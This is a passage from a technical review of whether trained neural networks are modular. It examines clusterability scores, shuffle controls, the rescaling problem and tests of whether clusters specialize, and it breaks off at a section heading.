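| | n-cut | Average of 100 shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Five of the six networks were more clusterable than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and Inception-V3 was more clusterable than all but one. The comparison included only one copy of each network, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

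Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 have the lowest n-cuts, but versions with shuffled weights score almost as low. Shuffling preserves the layout of the layers and the mix of weight sizes in each layer, so most of the low score must come from these two properties. Filan and colleagues say that Inception-V3's low n-cut is probably due to its modular architecture. An analyst can learn that architecture from the design documents without clustering the network.

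### Tasks that reward parallel processing

If clusters form because parts of a network compute different things independently, tasks with independent parts should produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image consists of two narrowed images side by side. In the "same" version, both halves show the same digit, and the network has to name it. In the "diff" version, the two digits are random, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the "diff" task by using separate neurons for each half and combining their results at the end. Separate neurons are less useful for the "same" task, because either half gives the answer. The clothing version works the same way, with each type of garment assigned a number.

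All 20 "diff" networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, but only 13 of the 20 "same" networks were. For pruned digit networks, the average gap between network and shuffles was 0.72 in the "diff" version and 0.11 in the "same" version. For clothing, the gaps were closer, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the "diff" networks had higher n-cuts, so they were less clusterable in absolute terms. The "diff" tasks were harder, with test accuracy on clothing of about 72 percent compared with 94 percent, so some of the difference might come from how much the networks had to learn rather than from the independence of the halves.

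CNNs needed a different design because their channels do not naturally separate left from right. The "stack" datasets put the two images in separate input channels instead. The effect was in the expected direction but weak. Four of the 20 "diff" networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, compared with none of the 20 "same" networks.

Two further experiments gave opposite results on whether tasks with separable parts produce clusterable networks. In the first, MLPs received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x²y. A network can save work by computing each term once and reusing it. Of 30 such networks, 28 were more clusterable than all their shuffles, including most of those with L1 or L2 regularization. In the second, MLPs learned a mixture of two datasets, one of digits and one of images in which to count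 vertical lines. If different regions specialized in different kinds of image, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either dataset alone. Instead, their n-cuts fell between those of the single-dataset networks. Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are too artificial for this result to generalize with confidence.

### Reliable differences can be small

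Golechha and colleagues' results for ordinary training were much less encouraging. They took a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and divided the neurons on either side of a layer into two clusters. The score C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, and it fell as they increased the number of clusters. Clustering weights by whether they changed together during training helped only a little. They call the clusters "highly enmeshed" because about 40 percent of the squared weight runs between them.

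This is compatible with the results of Filan and colleagues, because a difference can be statistically reliable and still too small to be useful. For example, ResNet-34's n-cut is less than 1 percent below the average n-cut of its shuffles, but this gap is dozens of standard deviations because the shuffles barely differ from each other.

An analyst who wants to study clusters separately needs to know what share of an average cluster's connection weight leads to other clusters, which is the n-cut divided by the number of clusters. All five pruned digit MLPs with dropout are more clusterable than all their shuffles, but this share is still about 70 percent, compared with 77 percent for the shuffles and about 86 percent before training. Even in the best group of VGG networks it is about half, so the clusters in both kinds of network are far from being Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

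The number of clusters complicates the comparison. With two clusters, the pruned MLPs of Filan and colleagues had n-cuts of about 0.33, meaning that about 17 percent of the weight left each cluster. The shuffled networks did just as well, probably because the algorithm was separating early layers from late ones, which cuts few connections however the weights are arranged. These n-cuts look much better than a C of 0.6, but C is calculated within one layer of weights, so it can't benefit from such a split.

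The 0.6 also calls for caution, because chance gives 0.5 only if the two clusters are equal in size. If one cluster held 72 percent of the neurons on each side of the layer and the other held 28 percent, randomly placed weights would also give a C of about 0.6. On the other hand, the published algorithm groups a layer's inputs and outputs separately and has no step for matching the two sets of groups. A poor match would make a network look less clusterable than it is. Scores for shuffled weights would help settle both questions, but Golechha and colleagues do not report them.

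### Language models

There are very few measurements of this kind on language models. Golechha and colleagues scored Pythia-70m, a small model with about 70 million parameters, before they trained it to be modular:

| Clusters | C | Chance (1/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

With two clusters, the result is the same as for the CNN. With more clusters, C is close to chance and sometimes below it. A method that found the best clusters should not score below chance, so these scores may partly reflect the matching problem. They aren't evidence of modules, but modules could still exist.

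Unlike the networks described so far, language models are transformers, in which neurons and attention heads (units that move information between words) all read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. A head can pass information to a later one if the later head reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well these directions line up for every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Before training, about 5 percent of pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, as expected. After training, 70 to 89 percent were, with some pairs lined up far more than chance would predict and others far less.

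Connections can be far from random without forming clear clusters. Wang linked the unusually strongly coupled heads among GPT-2's 144 and searched for the division with the highest Q. The algorithm found five communities with a Q of 0.283, and repeated runs gave similar divisions. Wang gives no chance level for this Q, but we can estimate one from Guimerà and colleagues' work on random graphs. Scaling their result to this graph's density of about 11 links per head gives a Q of roughly 0.25 from chance alone. This estimate is crude because it ignores the layers and the different strengths of the links, but it suggests that the communities are not much clearer than chance would produce.

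GPT-2's neurons show a similar contrast. Wang found 140,927 pairs in which one neuron's output direction noticeably aligns with a later neuron's input direction, compared with 14 expected by chance. But these are only about one in 4,400 of GPT-2's more than 600 million eligible pairs.

Two other studies of transformers are narrower. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) compares the neurons that process rare words with 100 random groups of the same size, and reports that the rare-word neurons are not clustered. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) comes closest to repeating the test of Filan and colleagues, but on a transformer that classifies images. It divides the neurons of each block into 12 clusters and compares the n-cut with 20 shuffles. Pruning made the weights more modular, as it had in MLPs, but did not make the computation more modular.

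## How much of the score only reflects the sizes of the weights?

A clusterability score depends only on the sizes of a network's weights and which neurons they connect, so a low n-cut might reflect little more than weight sizes. A network without meaningful modules could have a low n-cut for three reasons. Its weights may be so uneven that an algorithm finds clusters wherever the large ones happen to be. Some neurons may have much more total weight than others. And different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function but get different scores.

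### Uneven weights

The shuffle control accounts for uneven weights, and it also shows how much the sizes of the weights alone can affect the score. Shuffled copies of the pruned digit MLPs with L1 regularization had an average n-cut of 2.72, which would look impressive to anyone who didn't know the weights had been placed at random.

The L2-trained networks with n-cuts near zero had such low values because they contained tiny, nearly disconnected groups of neurons. Suppose a connection of weight 0.01 links two neurons, and all their other connections add up to 0.0002. The pair has a volume of 0.0202, and only about 1 percent of that comes from connections to other neurons. The pair therefore counts as a nearly perfect module, even though its weak connections probably contribute almost nothing to the output.

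Filan and colleagues sensibly retrained these networks, but this meant discarding networks because of their scores, so the published n-cuts for L2 training describe only networks without this fault. Shuffled copies with very low n-cuts stayed in the comparison, as the L1 average shows. This makes it harder for a trained network to have a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, so the retraining probably didn't exaggerate relative clusterability.

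In pruned networks, shuffling only the non-zero weights showed that the pattern of surviving connections explains part of the score but not all of it. The pattern matters especially in networks trained with dropout. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, shuffled copies of these networks had much lower n-cuts when the shuffle kept the pattern than when it didn't.

### The same function with a different score

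Multiplying a ReLU neuron's total input by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number, so if we then divide its outgoing weights by that number, the network's function doesn't change. This is called a rescaling symmetry. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that we can rescale all the hidden neurons at once, each by a different number.

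Suppose a network has inputs a and b, hidden ReLU neurons c and d, and outputs e and f. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 0.9, and the weights from a to d and from b to c are 0.1. All four weights in the second layer are 0.5. If the clusters are {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}, each has a volume of 4.0 and the edges between them have a total weight of 1.2, so the n-cut is 1.2/4.0 + 1.2/4.0 = 0.60.

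Now multiply the weights and biases of c and d by 10, and divide their outgoing weights by 10. If the biases are zero and the inputs are a = 1 and b = 0, the activations of c and d change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 9 and 1. Output e was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and it is now 0.05 × 9 + 0.05 × 1, which is still 0.5. But the score has changed:

| | First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | n-cut | Q |
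|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| In × 10, out ÷ 10 | 9 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| In ÷ 10, out × 10 | 0.09 and 0.01 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

On its own, the first layer has an n-cut of 0.2 and the second has an n-cut of 1.0. The whole network's n-cut is an average of the two, weighted by how much connection weight each layer has. If s is the number that multiplies the incoming weights, then

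n-cut = (0.2s² + 1) / (s² + 1)

By choosing s, we can get any score between 0.2 and 1.0 without changing what the network does. The score C of Golechha and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies to one layer at a time. In all three versions, C is 0.988 for the first layer and 0.5 for the second. But C can change when neurons in the same layer get different multipliers, since that makes some neurons count for more than others.

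Other multipliers can distort n-cut even more. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of c by 10, divide those of d by 10, and adjust their outgoing weights to compensate. Neuron c now has strong connections to both inputs and weak ones to both outputs, while d has the reverse. The best division becomes {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, with an n-cut of only 0.02. These new clusters come entirely from our choice of multipliers, although the score makes the network look almost perfectly modular.

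Other measures have had the same problem. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that rescaling undermined some measures of how flat the loss is around a trained network's weights. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can arbitrarily change the order of neurons ranked by how much their activations vary. The paper fixes this by multiplying the variance of each neuron's activation by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Rescaling by s multiplies one of these by s² and divides the other by s², so the product stays the same.

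The multipliers that training produces can depend on the regularization. All rescaled versions of a network have the same basic loss because they give the same outputs, but their L2 penalties can differ. If a neuron's incoming squared weights add up to A and its outgoing ones to B, rescaling by s changes their L2 penalty to s²A + B/s², ignoring the bias. This is lowest when the two terms are equal. In the example, A is 0.82 and B is 0.5, so the penalty is lower for a version with an n-cut of 0.65 than for the original, which has an n-cut of 0.60. A difference in n-cut between networks trained with and without L2 might therefore come partly from how each kind of training scales the neurons.

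### Why shuffling a whole layer may be too lenient

The shuffle control does not solve the rescaling problem, because it does not preserve each neuron's total weight. Consider a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and 100 outputs, in which every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. The graph ignores signs, so it has no clusters, and its best two-way n-cut is 1.0. If we multiply the incoming weights of half the hidden neurons by 10, divide those of the other half by 10, and rescale the outgoing weights to compensate, the n-cut falls to 0.02, for the same reason as before.

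Shuffling each layer scatters the large weights over all the neurons. The shuffled copies have no clear division, and by a rough estimate their n-cuts stay above 0.8. The original network's n-cut would be well below all of theirs, even though we created its clusters by rescaling. The low p-value would correctly indicate that the large weights aren't placed at random, but their concentration in particular neurons doesn't mean the network has modules.

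A stricter control would keep each neuron's total incoming weight and total outgoing weight, and randomize only which neurons it connects to. In this example, every such copy would have the same n-cut of 0.02, so the network's score would correctly not look unusual. The two totals must be kept separate because each hidden neuron's combined total is 505 after the rescaling, so a control that kept only the combined total would not capture the difference between incoming and outgoing weight. Q has this weakness because its baseline uses each neuron's combined total, and it would be 0.49 here, almost the maximum for two clusters.

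A stricter control also allows fewer shuffles. The four-neuron network from the earlier sections has six possible shuffles, but only two of them keep every neuron's total at 1.0, and both have an n-cut of 0.2, so that network could never count as unusual under this test. Large layers allow many more shuffles, so this should be less of a problem for real networks.

Nobody seems to have published such a control for the n-cut of trained networks, but one exists for brain networks. Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, described random networks that preserve each node's number of connections and the network's weights, and approximately preserve each node's total weight. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) calls the usual degree-preserving baseline too lenient for brains, because swapping connections freely creates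 many more long ones than a brain has. Rubinov and Sporns's method would have to be adapted to layered networks, where free swapping would create connections that skip layers, so swaps would have to stay within each layer.

Research on connectomes, maps of the connections in a nervous system, shows how much the choice of control can matter. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a network wired like a connectome seemed to have an advantage over randomly wired ones. The difference in loss was close to zero when the networks had the same initialization and the random ones preserved each neuron's number of connections. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) tested connectomes as reservoirs, which are fixed networks with a trained output layer. It compared several controls and found that the placement of weights on unchanged wiring accounted for 40 to 96 percent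 of each apparent effect.

The 96 percent came from Rubinov and Sporns's own procedure, so keeping the totals doesn't guarantee a clean test. A control can evidently add structure of its own. Another control, which assigned the largest weights to connections between the nodes with the largest totals, produced a correlation of 0.987 between a connection's weight and the totals of the nodes it joins, compared with 0.437 in real connectomes. It still preserved the totals less accurately than a slower search did.

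Even careful studies preserve only some of the neurons' weight totals in their controls. The main control in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of a fly larva's brain, preserves every neuron's total outgoing weight but not its total incoming weight. It uses 1,000 random copies, which allow a p-value as low as about 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for 50 shuffles. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) uses a looser control, comparing its artificial networks with random permutations of the weight matrix.

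For pruned networks, shuffling only the non-zero weights partly controls for uneven totals. It preserves the number of connections into and out of each neuron, and a neuron's total probably depends a lot on how many connections remain, since pruning usually removes the smallest weights. The real networks still scored lower than the shuffled copies. This is the best available evidence that uneven totals do not explain all of their relative clusterability, but unpruned networks have no equivalent test because they have no zeros to hold in place.

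### Normalizing the weights

One way to address the rescaling problem is to choose a standard version of each network before scoring it. Filan and colleagues do this when they train for clusterability, but for ordinary MLPs they compute the n-cut from the trained weights without standardizing them. Including batch normalization in the edge weights of their CNNs only partly solves the problem, because we can still multiply a channel's batch normalization scale and offset by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output.

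A simple rule would be to make each hidden neuron's total incoming weight equal its total outgoing weight. All three versions in the table would then score 0.60, and the weights in the 100-neuron example would all return to 0.5 in size. Other rules are just as reasonable but give different scores. Making each neuron's incoming and outgoing sums of squares equal gives 0.65, and setting each incoming sum of squares to 1 gives 0.56. Normalized scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same rule.

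Another solution is to use quantities that rescaling can't change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses the path-lifting, which is built from the products of weights along paths. The path from a through c to e has a product of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in the original network and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 in the rescaled one. In every version, the paths that stay inside one cluster account for 45 percent of the total. A clusterability score could use this share, although the number of paths grows very quickly with depth.

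### Graphs built from activations

Researchers can also avoid the problem by ignoring the weights and connecting neurons that behave alike. Hod and colleagues ran their networks on a set of images and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of neurons' totals before the ReLU, which compares how the two neurons rank the images. They squared the correlation to get the edge weight. Multiplying a neuron's totals by 10 doesn't change its ranking of the images, so rescaling doesn't change this graph. Clusters from these graphs did about as well as clusters from weights on the tests of local specialization. If arbitrary scales had badly distorted the weight graphs, the correlation graphs might have done clearly better. But these tests assess each clustering separately, so the two methods may have found different groups.

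Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) give more direct evidence in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They clustered the hidden neurons of 249 small digit classifiers by maximizing Q, using four measures of similarity. Some measures compare how two neurons respond to inputs, and others compare how they affect the output. Each measure has a raw version, which depends on the scale of the neurons, and a normalized version, in which the scale cancels out. Switching between the raw and normalized versions made little difference to which neurons were grouped together, so the scales in these networks were probably not uneven enough to determine the clusters. However, with stronger L1 or L2 regularization, normalization mattered more for the measures based on effects on the output.

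Activation graphs have problems too. Dropout raised Q more than any other regularization Lange and colleagues tried. They attribute this to neurons becoming near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can stand in when another is switched off, and suggest this may also explain why dropout makes weights more clusterable. Correcting for scale wouldn't remove these groups of near-copies, even though they reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

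### How far the objection holds

The objection that the score only reflects the sizes of the weights is largely right for absolute clusterability. Uneven weights can lower the n-cut even when they are placed at random, a few tiny groups can bring it close to zero, and rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes. An n-cut computed from raw weights is therefore a poor basis for comparing networks, particularly those trained with different regularization.

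Relative clusterability depends less on the sizes of the weights. If a network is more clusterable than its shuffled copies, its weights are arranged in a way that chance rarely produces, so their sizes alone can't explain the result. But the arrangement may consist partly of neurons with unusually large total incoming or outgoing weight, which a comparison with whole-layer shuffles would wrongly count as clustering. Small differences, such as the 0.9 percent gap for ResNet-34, are the most doubtful. Researchers could check existing networks by balancing each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weight, then comparing the network's n-cut with those of shuffles that preserve these totals.

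## Do the clusters found in a network do distinct jobs?

Some clusters in trained networks matter more than random groups of neurons, and some contain neurons that respond to the same visual patterns. But the typical cluster doesn't stand out in either way, and there is little evidence that damaging different clusters impairs different abilities. Most of what we know comes from Hod and colleagues, who tested the clusters of image classifiers for local specialization.

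### How the test works

Hod and colleagues studied six kinds of network: MLPs and small CNNs trained on handwritten digits, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet networks VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18. They trained five networks of each of the first three kinds and used one published copy of each of the others. The test has five steps:

1. Turn the network into a graph, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activity as edges.
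2. Divide the graph by spectral clustering into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. The researchers clustered either the whole network at once or each layer separately, so with two kinds of edge there were four clusterings per network.
3. Split each cluster by layer, because early and late layers tend to represent different things. The part of a cluster that lies in one layer is a subcluster.
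4. Measure some property of the subcluster, such as how much accuracy the network loses without it.
5. Measure the same property for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and rank the subcluster among the 20.

The researchers looked for two properties. A subcluster is important if ablating it makes the network much less accurate on test images. It is coherent if its neurons are all associated with the same feature of the input. The researchers measured coherence in three ways.

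The first measure is the class range. After ablating a subcluster, the researchers calculated the accuracy lost on each class of image and subtracted the smallest loss from the largest. If a subcluster helps to recognize only cats, ablating it should reduce accuracy on cats but not on trucks, so the range should be large.

The other two measures use a synthetic image. An algorithm adjusts the image to push the neurons' values before the ReLU as far from zero as it can, in either direction. The first measure, the image score, is the sum of the absolute values of these results. A high score suggests that the neurons detect related features, since one image can strongly affect them all. The second measure is the entropy of the network's output for this image, which is low when the network assigns the image mostly to one class.

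### Fisher statistics and effect measures

Each subcluster's rank becomes a number p. The highest of the 20 gets 0.025, the next gets 0.075, and so on down to 0.975. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p over all n subclusters in a network:

Fisher statistic = (1/n) Σ −ln pᵢ

A subcluster ranked first contributes 3.69, and one ranked last contributes 0.03. If the ranks are random, the average is 0.98. A higher value means that more subclusters rank near the top than chance would produce. Under chance, the statistic multiplied by 2n approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which provides a p-value. After correcting for the number of tests, Hod and colleagues counted p-values up to 0.025 as significant.

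The effect measure uses the size of the difference instead of the rank. If x is the value for a subcluster and μ is the average for its random groups, the effect measure is the average over subclusters of

2x / (x + μ)

This score is 1 when a subcluster matches the random average, 1.33 when it has twice that value, 0.67 when it has half, and 0 when ablating it has no effect. The score cannot exceed 2.

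### A few important clusters

These are the results for importance. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure:

| | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
| CNN, digits | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
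| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |

All the Fisher statistics except the 1.10 are significantly above chance, so clustering finds more highly important groups than random selection does. Yet 13 of the 20 effect measures are below 1, and only five are more than two standard errors above 1. Hod and colleagues explain that clustering can find some very important subclusters even when the typical subcluster is as important as a random group or less so. They count this as a positive result because the method has found some specialized groups.

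For example, suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 40 contribute to the output and 60 are idle. The algorithm divides them into five clusters of 20, two containing only working neurons and three only idle ones. A random group of 20 contains about eight working neurons. If accuracy falls in proportion to the number of working neurons removed, the two working clusters rank above all their random groups in accuracy lost, and the three idle clusters rank below all of theirs. The Fisher statistic is (2 × 3.69 + 3 × 0.03) / 5, or about 1.49, which is well above chance even though three of the five clusters do nothing.

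The effect measure in this example is only 0.57, even though the average accuracy drop is exactly the same for the five clusters as for random groups. This happens because a subcluster with no accuracy drop lowers the measure more than a subcluster with twice the drop of a random group raises it. The 0.68 for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't prove that their clusters were less important on average than random groups, since very uneven importance alone might explain it.

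The same asymmetry makes effect measures above 1 more convincing. VGG-16's highest, 1.21, implies that the average accuracy drop from removing a subcluster is at least 50 percent larger than from removing a random group. This is the study's best evidence that clusters are important in general, but it comes from a single network.

The example also shows that a high Fisher statistic doesn't require a division of labour. The 40 working neurons might all do the same job, in which case the algorithm has only separated strongly connected neurons from weakly connected ones. Comparing with random groups can't rule this out, because the groups match a subcluster's size and layer but not how strongly its neurons are connected. Shuffling a whole layer, when used as a control for the n-cut, has a similar weakness. However, clusters found from activations, without using the weights, also had significant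 Fisher statistics, so connection strength is probably not the whole explanation.

### Visual patterns but not classes

Coherence depends on how we measure it. These are the Fisher statistics and effect measures for the image score:

| | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.21 / 1.02 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.36 / 1.03 |
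| CNN, digits | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The five exceptions are all four statistics for the small CNNs and the 1.00 for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Most differences are small. Outside CIFAR-10, the largest effect measure is 1.10, which corresponds to an image score about 20 percent above that of random groups.

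The image score also depends on the scale of the neurons, so neurons with large weights could score highly as a group without having anything in common. This probably doesn't explain most of the results, because rank correlations ignore scale, and clusters based on them did about as well as clusters based on weights, or better.

The clusters showed almost no coherence with respect to class labels. For the class range, only two of 20 Fisher statistics were significant, both for CIFAR-10 networks clustered by weights, and every effect measure was below 1. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistics were between 0.49 and 0.70, far below chance. Ablating one of its clusters reduced accuracy more than ablating a random group did, but the loss was usually spread more evenly over the classes. Results for the entropy of the output were significant in only four of 20 conditions.

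Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tended to perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. This is reasonable, since a group of neurons that detects fur, for example, would help with many kinds of animal. But a test of functional modularity must compare the damage to different functions, and the class range is the only measure in the study that does this. The image score shows only selectivity, which is weaker evidence. We would need a list of a network's real sub-tasks to look for a double dissociation, and nobody has one for an ordinary image classifier.

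The evidence is clearer for a task with known parts. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs on the version of the "halves" task in which the network adds two digits shown side by side. They clustered the first hidden layer and drew a picture for each cluster by correlating its neurons' activity with every pixel. Almost all the clusters were selective for one half of the image, noticeably more so than random groups of the same size. They offer this only as an illustration. The first layer is the easiest place to find such a split because its neurons connect directly to the pixels, and the pictures don't show whether ablating a cluster would affect only one digit.

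### What else could explain the results

Redundancy could make a cluster both important and coherent. Suppose ten neurons are near-copies. A random group will usually contain only one or two of them, so when that group is ablated, the remaining copies can make up for the loss. Ablating a cluster that contains all ten removes their function. Such a cluster does have a job, but studying it teaches the analyst little more than studying one of its neurons would.

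Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't the only cause of their results. Clustering by activations should find near-copies better than clustering by weights, but it didn't reliably produce more important or more coherent clusters. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, activation clusters had much higher image scores than weight clusters, as we would expect if near-copies were responsible. These networks were trained with dropout, which Lange and colleagues found makes neurons redundant. Hod and colleagues also compared them with unregularized networks, which should be less redundant, but the paper prints the same figures for the unregularized networks under two different tests, so the comparison can't show whether redundancy explains the higher scores.

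The number of clusters seems to matter less. With 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16, the CIFAR-10 networks gave broadly similar results.

Even if the results hold, Hod and colleagues warn that importance and coherence may not reliably indicate specialization that a person can understand. Their method doesn't identify what sub-task a group performs or how the groups relate to each other. They recommend using it to screen for groups of neurons that deserve closer study, which is much less useful than being able to understand a network one module at a time.

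Later summaries by the same researchers vary in confidence. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, call image classifiers "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which is a stronger claim than these tables justify. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, repeats the tables and concludes more cautiously that some, but not all, of the groups clustering finds are important and coherent. He adds that it is unclear how clusters help us understand a network if they do not perform different sub-tasks.

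Other evidence for specialized groups doesn't depend on graph clustering. Hod and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers inspected a network by hand and found neurons for different parts of a car feeding into a car detector. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports signs that related functions group together even in networks designed without branches. Specialized groups may therefore exist in ordinary networks even where spectral clustering fails to isolate them.

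### Similar inputs or similar effects

Whether two neurons do the same job depends on whether we compare what they respond to or what effect they have. Suppose two neurons in a digit classifier both respond to a loop at the top of the image, but one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9. A third neuron might respond to a straight stem and also raise the score for 9, so it would have the same effect as the second neuron while responding to a different feature.

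Lange and colleagues tested whether this choice changes the modules that an algorithm finds. They call measures based on inputs "upstream" and measures based on effects "downstream", and used two of each:

| | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|
| Covariance (upstream) | their activations rise and fall together, or in opposition, across images |
| Input sensitivity (upstream) | small changes to the same pixels affect both |
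| Output sensitivity (downstream) | small changes in their activations affect the same class scores |
| Loss Hessian (downstream) | the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the activation of the other |

The last measure is the average over images of |∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|, where L is the loss and hᵢ and hⱼ are the two neurons' activations. If changing one neuron's activation alters how much the other affects the loss, that suggests they contribute to the same function. Each measure had a raw and a normalized version, making eight in total.

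For each measure, the researchers clustered every hidden layer separately by maximizing Q, which also determined the number of clusters. Layers of 64 neurons rarely had more than six. The researchers then compared the clusterings from different measures, using an index that is low when two clusterings are unrelated and high when one predicts the other.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two families showed little agreement. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give similar results. They found the same split when they repeated the experiment with wider and deeper networks.

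Disagreement between clusters isn't always serious, because two measures might give different clusters even if both sets score almost equally well under either measure. Lange and colleagues tested this by taking the best clusters for one measure and computing their Q under another. The results confirmed the split between upstream and downstream, so it isn't just an accident of which near-best division the algorithm returned.

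Agreement between measures doesn't always mean that a network has learned modules either. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, which have not learned any jobs. The upstream measures agreed only after training, and Lange and colleagues found little agreement among them when regularization was weak. Training also made the two families of measures slightly more similar, but they still differed greatly.

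These findings may help explain why Hod and colleagues found coherence for visual patterns but not for classes. The image score depends on what activates a group of neurons, whereas the class range depends on what the network loses without them. If grouping neurons by the two kinds of similarity produces different clusters, a cluster can be coherent by one standard but not by the other. An analyst would then have to choose between modules that respond to related inputs and modules that contribute to related outputs, and might need both to follow a whole computation.

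Digit classification is a limited test of this because it may have no meaningful modular solution. Lange and colleagues think it plausible that the two definitions will agree better in larger models trained on more structured tasks.

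## Does building a network from separate parts make the parts specialize?

Building a network from separate parts is not enough to make the parts specialize. In the clearest experiments, parts specialize when they receive different inputs, have almost no connections between them, or are too small to do the whole task alone. The designer chooses the modules in these experiments, so researchers don't have to rely on an algorithm to find them, as they do with clusters discovered after training.

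### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman built small recurrent networks, which feed their activations from one time step into the next. Each network has two modules of n neurons. Each module is fully connected internally, but only a fraction p of the n² possible connections run from each module to the other. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons, giving 625 possible connections in each direction, and receives one handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the two digits, following the odd-or-even task described earlier. The task is nearly ideal for a division of labour, because each module only has to send the other one bit indicating whether its own digit is odd.

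The fraction p determines the modularity score. A share 1/(1 + p) of all connections lies inside modules, and random placement would put half of them there, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5, the maximum for two modules, as p approaches 0.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways, each time after freezing the trained network:

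- **Probing:** They trained a small classifier to read each digit from the activations of one module.
- **Ablation:** They trained a classifier to read the digits from both modules, then blanked out one module and measured the loss of accuracy for each digit.
- **Correlation:** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activations remained.

Each method scores every pairing of module and digit, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialization is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialization is half the difference between the two modules' specializations. For example, if a probe identifies a module's own digit 95 percent of the time and the other digit 50 percent of the time, and random guessing is right 10 percent of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.44,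 a difference of 0.5. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's specialization is also 0.5. A perfect division of labour would reach only about 0.89 by this method, because knowing whether the other digit is odd or even lets a probe guess it correctly one time in five.

Specialization was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only near the maximum. At a Q of 0.4, p is 1/9, or about 69 connections in each direction between modules, so only 10 percent of a module's connections lead out of it. In the pruned digit MLPs with dropout that Filan and colleagues scored, about 70 percent of an average cluster's connection weight led out. The comparison is rough, since those networks had twelve clusters and the score used connection weights rather than counts, but clusters in ordinary networks are clearly much less separate than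 modules that barely specialized.

Q may also overstate how separate these modules were. It counts connections without weighting them by strength, and training can make the 69 connections strong. They can carry much more than the one bit the task requires. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure.

### Conditions that produce specialization

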